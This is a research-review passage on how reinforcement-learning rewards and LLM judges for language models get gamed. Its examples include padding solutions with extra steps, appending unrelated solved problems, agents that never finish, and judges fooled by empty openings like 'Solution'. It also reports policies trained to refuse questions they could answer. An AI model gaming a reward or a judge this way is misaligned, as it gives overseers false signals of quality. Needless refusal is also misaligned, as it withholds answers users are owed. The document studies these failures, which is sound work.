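A judge that reads the whole solution before giving a verdict avoids the left-to-right problem. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained such a judge without human labels or known answers. They had a model check each solution 16 times and labeled each step by majority vote. The trained judge explains its verdict on each step, then gives a yes or no for the whole solution.

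One of their rewards combined the share of correct steps with the final verdict:

reward = 0.4 × (correct steps / all steps) + 0.6 × verdict.

The policy responded by splitting its work into smaller steps. It solved one problem in 19 steps at training step 80 but took 39 at training step 270, spreading simple additions over several lines. If a solution has one wrong step, going from 19 steps to 39 raises the reward by only about 0.01. But because GRPO rescales score differences, even a tiny difference in reward can determine which answer the update favors when the verdicts are equal. This reward gave the lowest accuracy of the four the researchers tried.

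Another reward had the opposite effect. It gave each of the K steps in a solution +1/K if correct and −1/K if wrong, so a correct step was worth more in a solution with fewer steps. The policy soon began writing each solution as a single step, as it had in the PURE experiment. The judge still tried to divide the text into steps, but it usually marked the first part correct, so the policy was rewarded.

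Rewarding only the judge's final yes or no gave higher accuracy than rewarding the share of correct steps, and about the same as the 1/K reward. On six mathematics benchmarks, the policy trained on the verdict alone averaged 47.4 percent, compared with 43.9 for a policy trained on known answers and 34.5 before reinforcement learning. The reward also required exactly one marked final answer with nothing after it. Without this condition, the policy learned to append an unrelated problem that it could solve, the judge approved that solution, and accuracy on the actual problems fell to nearly zero. Under the same condition, a response of "Thank you." receives no reward.

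### Agents that gather evidence and never finish

Step scores can also leave a user without an answer when the policy does more work than before. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to edit movie trailers as an agent, a model that uses tools over many turns. In some tasks, it chose shots, put them in order or trimmed them. In the longest task, Fine Cut, it added sound and transitions to a sequence of shots.

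Each attempt got a score for the finished work, or zero if it delivered no result. The policy had at most 100 turns. In some runs, a second model also gave each turn +1 for new evidence, a verified correction or a substantial edit, 0 for routine file operations, and −1 for a demonstrated error.

| Measure | Score for the result only | With turn scores throughout | With turn scores phased out |
|---|---|---|---|
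| Turns per attempt | 45.1 | 82.4 | 56.9 |
| Tool calls per attempt | 52.2 | 165.8 | 99.5 |
| Attempts cut off by a limit | 0.3% | 44.1% | 6.2% |
| Average task score (0.284 before training) | 0.413 | 0.334 | 0.447 |

With turn scores throughout training, the agent looked at more images and reasoned for longer, but often reached a limit before settling on a result. On the shot-choosing tasks, its score fell to 0.482, only slightly above the 0.478 it would have earned by selecting every available shot. From about update 30 of 50, the turn scores kept rising while the scores for the finished work fell.

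The scoring rules may explain how this happened. Training compared each turn with the same-numbered turn in other attempts at the same task. If the policy was inspecting new footage at turn 30 of one attempt and writing its answer file at turn 30 of another, the first turn could get +1 and the second 0. The instructions gave no credit for merely producing a valid file, and on three of the four task types a small file was the entire deliverable. Zhao and colleagues explain it more generally, saying that the policy came to overuse behavior that had helped it early in training.

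To remedy this, the researchers kept the turn scores at full weight for 20 updates and then reduced them to zero over the next ten. The agent still inspected carefully but usually finished. Turn scores helped most on Fine Cut, where the task score was 0.201 without them, 0.239 when their weight was fixed, and 0.293 when they were phased out. The harm from a fixed weight therefore came on the shorter tasks. Each result comes from a single training run, and another run might produce different figures.

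### Faults found and faults invented

A critic can write about the whole answer, including what is missing from it, but it can also make up faults. The best-known early study of this problem is *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), by McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI. They trained a GPT-4 model, CriticGPT, to find mistakes in code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and then ranked several critiques of it. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings and used its scores to train CriticGPT.

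CriticGPT found many more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code themselves, even though the contractors spent about 50 minutes on a typical example. It also invented more bugs and raised more trivial objections than they did. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one. McAleese and colleagues compare this to the trade-off between precision and coverage.

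CriticGPT is itself trained on a judge's scores, and there are signs that it too learned to say less. After reinforcement learning alone, its complaints were more often correct, but its critiques could be less complete than ChatGPT's on bugs that people had previously found in ordinary ChatGPT answers. The raters' instructions favored accurate, concise critiques, which could explain the change. A difference in training compute also contributed. CriticGPT did better on both precision and coverage than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training.

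To get longer critiques, the researchers had the model write 28 candidates and chose the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + c × number of passages criticized.

Raising the constant c produced more complete critiques but also more false complaints. McAleese and colleagues don't know which setting is best for training another model. Finding out would require a separate training run for each setting, which they considered too expensive.

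The best setting probably depends on how the training run uses the critique. If every complaint lowers the policy's score, false complaints have the same effect as a judge rejecting correct claims, and longer answers give the critic more places to make them. A critic that misses faults leaves errors unpenalized. Human reviewers can reduce this trade-off by discarding false complaints. Teams of contractors and CriticGPT invented fewer faults than CriticGPT alone and found a similar number of real ones.

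### Checking the critic's complaints

DeepSeek replaced the human reviewer with another model. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a critic of mathematical proofs, which they call a verifier, and then used its scores to train a model to write proofs. The verifier lists the problems it finds and gives one of three scores:

- 1 for a complete proof with every step justified
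- 0.5 for a generally sound proof with minor errors or omitted details
- 0 for a proof with fatal errors or severe omissions, or one that doesn't address the problem

An empty page therefore scores zero, and an answer that leaves out details loses half a point. The policy must still prove any result it cites from the literature. This scale is very different from that of a critic that only subtracts points for false statements.

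Shao and colleagues first trained the verifier to match the scores that mathematicians had given a set of proofs. If the verifier used the required format, its reward was 1 minus the distance between its score and the mathematicians' score. But it could correctly score a flawed proof at 0.5 while describing a flaw that wasn't there. They therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported problems exist and justify the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating.

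The average rating of the verifier's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores remained equally accurate. But the meta-verifier supplied both the training reward and these ratings, so some of the increase could reflect critiques tailored to the meta-verifier rather than better critiques. Shao and colleagues offer better evidence from later in the project, when the two models labeled new proofs without human help. They report that these labels agreed well with experts' judgments, but they don't give a figure.

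### Paying for an honest self-assessment

At first, the proof-writing model tended to declare its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws in them. Shao and colleagues therefore had it write an assessment of each proof and give the proof a score. In the required format, the reward is

0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (1 − |own score − proof score|) × meta-verifier's rating of the assessment.

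The table shows the most that each combination can earn.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Policy claims 1 | Policy claims 0.5 | Policy claims 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

For any given proof, an accurate assessment earns the most. A failed proof earns up to 0.24 if the policy reports the failure and nothing if it reports complete success. Under the policy's instructions, the worst possible response is a wrong solution presented as correct.

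If the policy wrote no proof and gave itself a zero, it could also earn 0.24, the same as for a failed attempt that it assesses accurately. Trying therefore doesn't lower its reward as long as it judges its attempts well. But if it claims full marks for every attempt, then on problems it solves less than 24 percent of the time, it earns less on average by trying than by writing nothing and giving itself a zero. The policy could then learn to give up on hard problems before it learns to assess its work.

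The published results show no sign that this happened. The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. Human experts graded these proofs. On problems it didn't fully solve, the model typically identified the real gaps in its own proof.

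### Can a vague proof escape criticism?

The scale penalizes omissions, but only if the verifier detects them. An omission is harder to judge than a wrong equation, which the verifier can refute directly, because a sentence like "the remaining cases follow similarly" may be a reasonable shortcut or may skip the hardest part of the proof. If such sentences often went unpenalized, a policy would learn to write them.

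There is little direct evidence on how often this happens. The expert grades are reassuring because the proofs that experts graded as fully solving a problem had also passed all 64 of the verifier's checks. But the model had refined these proofs over as many as 16 rounds, starting from 64 attempts per problem. The grades are weaker evidence about the ordinary proofs that the policy writes in training, which usually get far less scrutiny. Shao and colleagues report no experiment on vagueness. One could take proofs with a known error, replace the faulty step with a vague sentence, and see whether the verifier's score rises.

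### What revision removes

Critics can also influence a policy through revision, as in Constitutional AI, where the policy trains on the revised answers. If revision tends to remove good material, the policy will learn from answers that lack it.

*Beyond Single-shot Writing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured such losses in five research agents, which search the web and write long reports. Experts had listed what a good report on each question should contain. After the first draft, a simulated user pointed out one missing item, asked for a change of format, or told the agent only to reflect and revise. A judge then checked every listed item again. The table gives the share of items at least partly covered in the first draft whose scores fell after the revision.

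| Agent | Told to reflect | Told of a missing item | Asked to change the format |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 14.9% | 29.7% | 14.8% |
| Sonar Deep Research | 20.5% | 34.3% | 27.8% |
| LangChain Open Deep Research | 8.5% | 38.6% | 23.9% |
| Tongyi Deep Research | 9.9% | 31.5% | 23.2% |
| DR Tulu | 11.4% | 23.5% | 14.0% |

The agents supplied the missing item more than 90 percent of the time, but damaged nearly a third of what they had already covered. Total coverage fell on all three sets of questions for every agent except DR Tulu, even though the user had asked for more content. More detailed instructions and a separate agent for revisions didn't solve the problem. Some of the losses could be noise, since a judge may score the same passage differently the second time. But noise alone wouldn't explain why one specific request did more than twice as much damage, on average,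 as a general instruction to reflect.

Experts wanted the report to include the items in this test, so losing them makes it less useful. The test doesn't show that the lost passages were factually correct. The criticism also concerned omissions, which an agent can't fix by deleting text, though deleting a sentence would immediately resolve a complaint that it is false.

Other results show that feedback can help considerably. *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave models up to five attempts at a task, with feedback after each failure. On one set of difficult reasoning tasks, models solved at most about 14 percent in five independent attempts, while the best model solved 50 percent with feedback. Some revisions addressed every complaint but still failed because they broke requirements that the previous attempt had met. Others left the answer unchanged.

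The tests in *Seq@K* count a task as solved only if the answer meets the full success criterion, so removing required material to satisfy a complaint doesn't help. If a training loop instead scores a revision only by how many of the critic's complaints it resolves, deleting a correct but criticized sentence scores as well as defending it with evidence, and takes less work.

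## Rewards that pay for "I don't know"

In many of the runs so far, policies scored higher by saying less because the scoring rule happened to favor it. Developers can also set a score for "I don't know" on purpose, to give a model an honest alternative to guessing. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. This is net scoring with a penalty of 1, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when the model is more than 50 percent confident.

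The researchers, most of them at Meta, used GRPO to train Llama-3.1-8B to answer factual questions from the CRAG dataset using retrieved documents. They also tried other rewards for abstaining and a two-valued reward that gave −1 to every response except a correct answer.

| Reward | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Two values | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
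| Three values, −0.5 for abstaining | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| Three values, 0 for abstaining | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| Three values, +0.5 for abstaining | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The two-valued reward produced the most correct answers but almost eliminated "I don't know" responses. When abstaining earned a reward of 0, wrong answers fell by more than half and correct answers still rose.

Raising the reward for abstaining from −0.5 to 0 reduced correct answers by 1.1 per 100 questions and wrong answers by 7.5. Raising it again to 0.5 removed another 6.1 correct answers but only 3.6 wrong ones. About 63 percent of the answers lost in that last step were correct. The policy was still following its incentive, because with a reward of 0.5, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the answer is more than 75 percent likely to be correct.

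### How group comparison changes the reward

GRPO compares each reply with the others to the same question, so the credit for abstaining depends on how the other replies scored. The table gives the advantages in four possible groups of eight replies.

| Group | Correct answer | "I don't know" | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 wrong, 2 abstentions | – | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1 correct, 5 wrong, 2 abstentions | +2.12 | +0.71 | −0.71 |
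| 4 correct, 2 wrong, 2 abstentions | +0.90 | −0.30 | −1.51 |
| 8 abstentions | – | 0 | – |

In the first group, the average reward is −0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Abstaining earns a reward of zero, which gives it an advantage of +1.73, so the update strongly reinforces "I don't know," even if the policy could have found the right answer on a ninth attempt.

Abstaining has a positive advantage whenever wrong answers in a group outnumber correct ones. Wei and colleagues classify every group with an abstention and at least one correct answer as discouraging abstention, but such a group can have more wrong answers than correct ones and so encourage it. When all eight replies are abstentions, they tie, and the model stops learning from that question.

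### Training runs that ended in silence

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) call this outcome the "abstention trap" in *KARL*. They trained the same Llama model with TruthRL's reward, but on Natural Questions, a set of questions people had typed into a search engine. Before training, the model got 38.7 percent of these right and 55.3 percent wrong. Early in training, groups with only wrong answers and abstentions were the most common of those that could influence how often the policy abstained. With a batch size of 64, the policy soon abstained on every question and stopped learning. With batches of 128 and 256, accuracy also dropped early, but less.

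In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) show that behavior can change sharply with the reward for abstaining. They trained two small models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, with +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The second column gives the confidence above which answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining.

| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Granite-3.3-2B: correct / abstained | Qwen-3-4B: correct / abstained |
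|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1% / 0% | 60.6% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4% / 7% | 60.0% / 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0% / 78% | 55.7% / 16% |
| +0.3 | 65% | 0% / 100% | 48.0% / 41% |

When they had to answer every question, the untrained Granite model got 46.8 percent right and the Qwen model 67.5 percent. Granite mostly stopped answering once the threshold passed its average accuracy. Qwen's average accuracy was just above the highest threshold, and it kept answering more than half the questions. The test had only about 100 questions, so these percentages are rough.

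With a reward of 0 for "I don't know", Granite got 15 percent right and 6 percent wrong. Its net score rose from about −6 to +9 points per 100 questions, so the run was a success by the reward alone, even though Granite gave two thirds fewer correct answers.

A policy can also fail to learn to abstain. On open-ended mathematics problems, the untrained Granite model almost never abstained when it had the option, so there were hardly any abstentions to reinforce. After training with a reward of −0.25 for abstaining, it still answered every problem.

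An inaccurate judge can also cause a collapse. When Wei and colleagues replaced their usual language-model judge with fixed rules, the policy abstained on 96.4 percent of questions and got none right. The rules probably rejected correct answers that were worded unexpectedly. With a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, abstaining scores best once a judge rejects more than half of all correct answers.

### Why the brake may not hold

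The KL penalty for drifting from the starting model might seem to protect against total silence. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, prove that it can fail to. In the class of policies they analyze, collapse requires three conditions:

- Answering every question loses points on average. With a penalty of k, this means that the average chance of being right is below k/(1 + k).
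- Weights shared by all questions control whether the policy answers, and they act on an internal signal with a limited range.
- The policy abstains as an action during training.

Because the policy uses the same weights for every question, an update that discourages answers to unknown questions also discourages answers to known ones. If the policy had a separate control for every question, it would settle close to the correct threshold on each.

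To see why the brake fails, let a be the probability that the policy answers, with a = σ(v) for some internal value v that starts at v₀. The reward pushes v with a strength of

a(1 − a) × (expected score for answering),

and the KL penalty pulls it back with a strength of

β × a(1 − a) × (v₀ − v).

The reward's push toward answering known questions and the pull back toward the starting policy both contain the factor a(1 − a), where a is the share of questions the policy answers. This factor is 0.25 when the policy answers half the time and about 0.0001 when it answers one question in 10,000. For a policy that at first answered 88 percent of questions, with β at 0.04, the pull back is only about 0.00004 once it answers one in 10,000. The reward's push shrinks by the same factor. The policy can still recover, but the theory predicts that this may take an extremely long time.

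A developer who watches only the average reward will see it improve. It starts below zero, since answering everything loses points, and rises toward zero as the policy stops answering. Che and colleagues show that the remaining loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is training time.

GRPO also distorts the incentive once answers become rare. Suppose a group contains one answer and seven abstentions. The answer's advantage is +2.65 if it is correct and −2.65 if it is wrong, whether the penalty is 1 or 9, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the penalty. A developer who sets a penalty of 9 wants answers only above 90 percent confidence, but the updates in such a group favor answering above 50 percent. On questions between the two thresholds, the policy should settle at about one answer per group, so the group size determines how often it answers, regardless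 of the penalty. Discarding tied groups and sampling again doesn't help, since the average push per generated reply stays the same.

Che and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen2.5-1.5B with trivia questions. They mixed questions the model usually got right with ones it usually got wrong, so that answering everything would lose points. On 500 other questions of the kind it could answer, the model's median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten updates in all three runs. When the researchers forced it to answer, it still got 94 to 97 percent right.

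A control run removed the reward signal from only the difficult questions, and the model kept answering the ones it knew. Penalties on the difficult questions had therefore caused the model to stop answering questions it knew. A larger model, with seven billion weights, also nearly stopped answering within ten updates. It recovered after about 6,000 more, though this was a single run.

These tests simplified the decision to abstain. The model's first word had to be one of two options, one that began an answer and one that began a refusal. The researchers didn't test freely worded refusals. Their theorem also doesn't strictly cover ordinary language models, which use the same weights to decide whether to answer and what to say, although the experiments used such models.

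### Why TruthRL avoided collapse

Che and colleagues see no conflict with TruthRL's reported success. TruthRL already uses a penalty of 1, so it makes no difference that GRPO resets every penalty to 1 when answers are rare. The training questions may also not have met the condition that answering everything loses points, particularly when the model had retrieved documents. TruthRL's figures support this explanation, since the untrained Llama model with documents got 48.8 percent of CRAG test questions right and 43.5 percent wrong.

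The results without documents fit less well. The untrained Llama and Qwen models both got more questions wrong than right, but after training, Llama answered 55 percent of CRAG questions and Qwen 34 percent. Che and colleagues point out that a rising reward over a normal training budget can't rule out a collapse in progress. Still, answering a third of the questions is far from the near-total silence in their experiment. Their conditions describe when collapse becomes possible, but may not be enough to predict it for a particular model.

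### Rewards that depend on the question

TruthRL treats an abstention the same way on every question. In TIAR, Pan and colleagues adjust its credit according to how well the policy's other attempts went. They compute the share p̂ of attempted answers in the group that are correct, and add

1 − 2p̂

to the advantage for abstaining. The adjustment is +1 if every attempt fails, 0 if half succeed and −1 if all succeed.

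Pan and colleagues add this after GRPO has computed the advantages. Changing the reward itself would also change the group's average, and therefore the credit for correct answers. In the group above with one correct answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions, the correct answer's advantage would fall from 2.12 to 1.54. When the researchers tried changing the reward, accuracy fell by about 0.8 points.

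TIAR's gains were small. It beat TruthRL's reward on 17 of 31 test sets, measured by a score that combines how many unanswerable questions a model declines with how often its abstentions are warranted. Each result comes from a single run, so winning 17 of 31 is hardly better than chance. An adjustment 0.3 times as large did worse than the full adjustment or none, which may also be noise. TIAR discourages needless abstention on easy questions. But when a model answers a question wrongly six times and abstains twice, TIAR raises the advantage for abstaining from 1.73 to 2.73, so on difficult questions it could speed up a collapse into abstention.

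KARL instead changes the rewards. If at least one answer in the group is correct, an abstention gets −1, the same as a wrong answer. If none is correct, an abstention gets +1. Training has two stages. In the first, half the questions use a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. If a group for one of these questions has only wrong answers and abstentions, every response gets 0, so the group can't push the policy toward abstaining. In the second stage, all questions use KARL's reward.

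The table compares the results on Natural Questions. The last column applies a penalty of 1.

| Model and reward | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" | Net score per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before training | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% | −16.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthRL's reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 23.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 26.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 23.0% | 44.5% | 32.5% | −21.5 |
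| Qwen2.5-7B, TruthRL's reward | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% | 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, KARL | 26.3% | 24.2% | 49.5% | 2.1 |

KARL produced more correct answers than TruthRL's reward with both models. With Qwen, it also produced almost five times as many wrong answers, and its net score was lower. Gao and colleagues prefer KARL based on a different reliability score, which penalizes heavy abstention more. Which policy is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

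KARL's definition of a solvable question helps explain the extra errors. If a policy has a one in ten chance of being right, eight attempts will include at least one correct answer 57 percent of the time. When they do, KARL penalizes abstaining, even though nine answers in ten would be wrong.

The first stage also has to leave some abstentions for the second to reinforce. When the researchers used only the plain reward in the first stage, the policy stopped sampling "I don't know" altogether, so the second stage couldn't bring it back.

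### Scoring a stated confidence

Another approach keeps abstention out of training. The policy answers every question and states how confident it is, and whoever deploys the model can withhold answers below a chosen confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use the reward

C − (q − C)²,

where C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. With a confidence of 0.9, a correct answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81.

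The subtracted term is the Brier score, a standard measure of how good a forecast is. For any answer, the expected reward is highest when q equals the true chance p that the answer is correct, and that maximum is p². The policy therefore also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. A wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero earns a reward of zero.

Some other scoring rules that reward honest confidence lack this property. If the Brier score is replaced with the logarithmic score, which has no limit on its penalty for confident errors, an honest attempt has a negative expected reward unless its chance of success is above about 65 percent. Below that, the policy earns a higher expected reward by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence, which is even less useful than "I don't know."

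Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. The model got 62.1 percent right, compared with 63.0 percent after training for correctness alone, but the typical gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy was 0.03 instead of 0.37. On six other sets of questions, the gap was 0.21 instead of 0.46. A gap of 0.21 would still put many answers on the wrong side of a confidence threshold.

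Che and colleagues recommend the same approach, with a weight above 1 on correctness. Without a reward for correctness, the model could score better by becoming less accurate. If it gets a question right 30 percent of the time, learning to answer it wrong would make its confidence easier to state accurately. In their tests on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share of answerable questions that cleared the confidence threshold rose from 47 to about 80 percent. But they read the confidence from the model's internal activations, so the result doesn't show that the model could state it in words.

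Both groups could check answers against known correct answers. If a language model judged the answers instead and gave credit to vague ones, a policy could earn points by hedging the answer itself, and the confidence score would only partly prevent this.

### A judge that silenced one kind of question

The studies above mostly count how often a model abstains. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, examine which questions a model stops answering. In 814 runs, they trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to answer short factual questions from memory or say "I don't know." A correct answer scored 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention 0.5. In GRPO, these rewards give the same advantages as TruthRL's rewards. Each run used 750 training questions and 120 updates.

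Some runs checked answers against an answer key. In others, a language model estimated the probability that an answer was correct, given the question but no key. Judges about the same size as the policy were too lenient when they accepted every answer they rated above 0.5. Qwen3.5-9B, for example, accepted 70 to 80 percent of the untrained models' answers, and the policies trained on its verdicts learned to answer every question.

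Yue and Vance therefore raised each judge's threshold until it accepted only 50 or 35 percent of those answers. For Qwen3.5-9B, the stricter setting required a probability of about 0.98 for Llama's answers. The judge gave "Rome" a 0.96 probability of being the capital of the Roman Republic, so it rejected the answer.

To test the effect, the researchers wrote new questions asking for the capitals of 270 former states and 65 present-day ones. Before training, Llama answered 187 of the former-state questions correctly. After training with the strict Qwen3.5-9B judge, it replied "I don't know" to 98 percent of those 187, including the questions about Yugoslavia and the Ottoman Empire. It still answered 99 percent of the present-day questions it had gotten right before training.

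The model's silence was clearly harmful, because it could still name most of the capitals it withheld. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know," it gave the correct capital for 94 percent of the former states it had refused to answer about.

### Twelve verdicts

The training set contained 17 questions about capitals of former states. Llama answered 12 of them correctly before training, and the judge rejected 11 of those answers. To test whether so few verdicts could have such a large effect, Yue and Vance copied the judge's rejections into a fixed list and changed only the verdicts on those 12 answers. For this test they used a more lenient version of the judge, which accepted as many answers as the answer key did.

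Llama refused 5 percent of the new former-state questions it could answer when all twelve were accepted, and 90 percent when all twelve were rejected. It abstained on only 8 and 6 percent of ordinary test questions, respectively, so the overall abstention rate did not reflect the difference. The researchers trained three models on each version, and every model trained with all twelve rejected refused far more of the questions about these capitals than any model trained with all twelve accepted.

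Rejecting only some of the twelve was enough to make Llama refuse most of these capitals. In a similar test with a copy of another judge's strict verdicts, it refused 31 percent with none of the twelve rejected, 85 percent with four rejected and 97 percent with all twelve rejected. The 31 percent shows that strictness causes some of the loss even without errors on this kind of question.

The policies also showed a larger gap between kinds of question than their judges did. One strict judge, OLMo-2, would have rejected 84 percent of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46 percent of those about present-day ones. After training with OLMo-2, Llama refused 89 percent of questions about former states and 5 percent of those about present-day ones.

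The refusals extended beyond former states. On new questions of the form "In what country is X?", Llama models trained with strict judges declined to answer 83 percent of those they had previously answered correctly and with high confidence. The figure was 42 percent for models trained with an answer key that rejected correct answers at random, so that they abstained equally often overall, and 3 percent for models trained with the normal answer key.

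### Why a jury failed and the model's own vote worked

The table gives the share of known former-state capitals that each model refused after training.

| Source of the verdicts | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 0% | 2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, default threshold | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, accepting 50% | 15% | 88% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, accepting 35% | 82% | 98% |
| Majority of five judges, accepting 35% | 85% | 95% |
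| The model's own vote | 9% | 11% |

The judges mostly made the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of combining them. When one strict judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76 to 88 percent of the time. The five-judge majority was better overall at telling right answers from wrong ones, but it rejected ten or eleven of the twelve former-state answers. A more lenient jury would have rejected fewer of them, but Yue and Vance didn't train a model with one.

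To base rewards on the model's own vote, the researchers sampled 32 of its answers to each training question before training. If at least 20 agreed, the researchers treated that answer as correct, whether or not it was. Otherwise, they rewarded only "I don't know". This method has no separate judge whose errors can cluster on one kind of question. Llama's samples agreed on all twelve former-state answers, so training rewarded those answers.

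Across six pairings of a model with a set of questions, policies trained on their own votes scored an average of only 0.2 points out of 100 lower than those trained with the answer key. The vote can't correct a mistake the model makes consistently, but the other sources of verdicts did little to correct such mistakes on new questions either. Yue and Vance estimate that the knowledge of a judge or answer key corrected about one additional answer per 100 new questions. Training mostly taught the models to abstain where their own samples had disagreed.

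The vote failed in one of the six pairings, Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, because the model was overconfident. Even when 28 of its 32 samples agreed, the answer was more likely wrong than right. With a cutoff of 20, training rewarded many wrong answers, and the model scored 3.4 points lower than it did when trained with the answer key. A cutoff of 27 fixed this, but choosing it required a sample of questions with known answers.

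Answer keys caused failures too. On one set of questions, the key rejected more than a third of the correct answers because their wording didn't match. The rejections were spread across all kinds of questions, and in four of six runs Qwen2.5-7B ended up abstaining on everything. In those runs it had also lost knowledge, getting 4 percent right when forced to answer, compared with 26 percent before training.

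A much stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, caused none of the former-state refusals, so not all model judges have the problem. The policies trained with it scored two points higher on average than those trained on their own votes. The problem appeared when Yue and Vance made weaker judges strict enough to teach abstention, and results at more lenient settings varied widely between runs. When Qwen3.5-9B accepted as many answers as the key did, individual Llama runs refused between 10 and 68 percent of the capitals.

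The main experiments cover models with seven to eight billion weights and answers a few words long. Yue and Vance also used a strong KL penalty and updated only a small set of added weights. They don't know whether the same thing happens in open-ended writing. In one test on a different task, the judges' rejections didn't concentrate on particular kinds of request, so the result was inconclusive.

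## Judges that accept refusals, hedges and empty openings

Developers can choose in advance how to score "I don't know", but a judge can also reward a nearly empty reply when nobody intended it to. Researchers have seen judges reward refusals of harmless requests and replies that contain only the opening words of a solution. The evidence on hedged answers is mixed.

### Solutions that stop at the first word

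Zhao, Liu and colleagues discovered the problem described in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) when one of their own training runs failed. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, was given a question, the known correct answer and the policy's response, and decided whether the response matched the answer. The policy earned one point for a match and nothing otherwise. During training, responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the policy drifted far from its starting point. It had learned to write only "Solution", "Thought process:" or "Let's solve this problem step by step.", which the judge kept accepting as matches.

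The process reward models that gave high scores to "Thank you." had no information about whether more text would follow, but this judge received the whole response and the correct answer.

To see how common the weakness was, the researchers gave a range of judges ten nearly empty replies: a blank space, a period, a comma, a colon, the three openings above, and the word for "solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. The questions came from five collections, three of them mathematical. The last column of the table gives each judge's agreement with people on 500 ordinary responses, measured by Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement.

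| Judge | Empty replies accepted, average | Highest rate for any reply on any collection | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% | – |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% | 0.70 |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | – |

Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people almost as well as GPT-4o did, yet it accepted more than four times as many empty replies. As with e-rater, accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor guide to how the judge would score replies that didn't try to answer.

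Acceptance rates also vary widely between replies, which the averages don't show. This matters because a policy needs to find only one reply that the judge accepts. General-Verifier, a model built for checking answers, accepted "Solution" less than 1 percent of the time on every collection, but it accepted "Thought process:" for 87 percent of the problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition.

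When the judge awards either one point or zero, the expected reward for an empty opening equals the rate at which the judge accepts it. Qwen2.5-72B accepted "Solution" on 90.9 percent of AIME problems, so a policy that could solve 40 percent of them would more than double its reward by answering only "Solution". o1 accepted each empty opening on at most 1.4 percent of these problems, so a policy that could solve 2 percent would earn more by attempting them.

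Even a low average rate of false acceptances carries some risk. If seven real attempts at a hard question all fail and the judge accepts one empty opening, GRPO strongly reinforces that opening.

### Why the judge says yes

Removing the question from the judge's instructions, leaving only the response and the correct answer, nearly eliminated these false acceptances in mathematics. Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance rate fell from 87.6 percent to zero on grade-school problems, from 78.7 to 2.8 percent on high-school problems, and from 54.0 percent to zero on AIME. When given the question, the judge may solve the problem itself, find that its result matches the correct answer, and accept the response without properly checking it.

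On NaturalReasoning, a collection of open-ended questions, the rate fell only from 62.3 to 50.1 percent. Zhao and colleagues recommend not showing the judge the question in mathematics, but warn that a judge often needs it for general reasoning.

Asking the judge to reason before deciding, and taking the majority of five verdicts, lowered the average rate for Qwen2.5-72B from 66.8 to 50.9 percent but raised it for Qwen2.5-7B from 12.6 to 40.4 percent.

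Larger judges weren't reliably better at rejecting empty replies either. Among Qwen2.5 models, those with 7 to 14 billion weights accepted fairly few empty replies and agreed often with GPT-4o's verdicts. The models with 32 and 72 billion weights accepted more empty replies. The smallest model accepted the fewest, but its verdicts on ordinary responses were close to chance.

### Training a judge on cut-off answers

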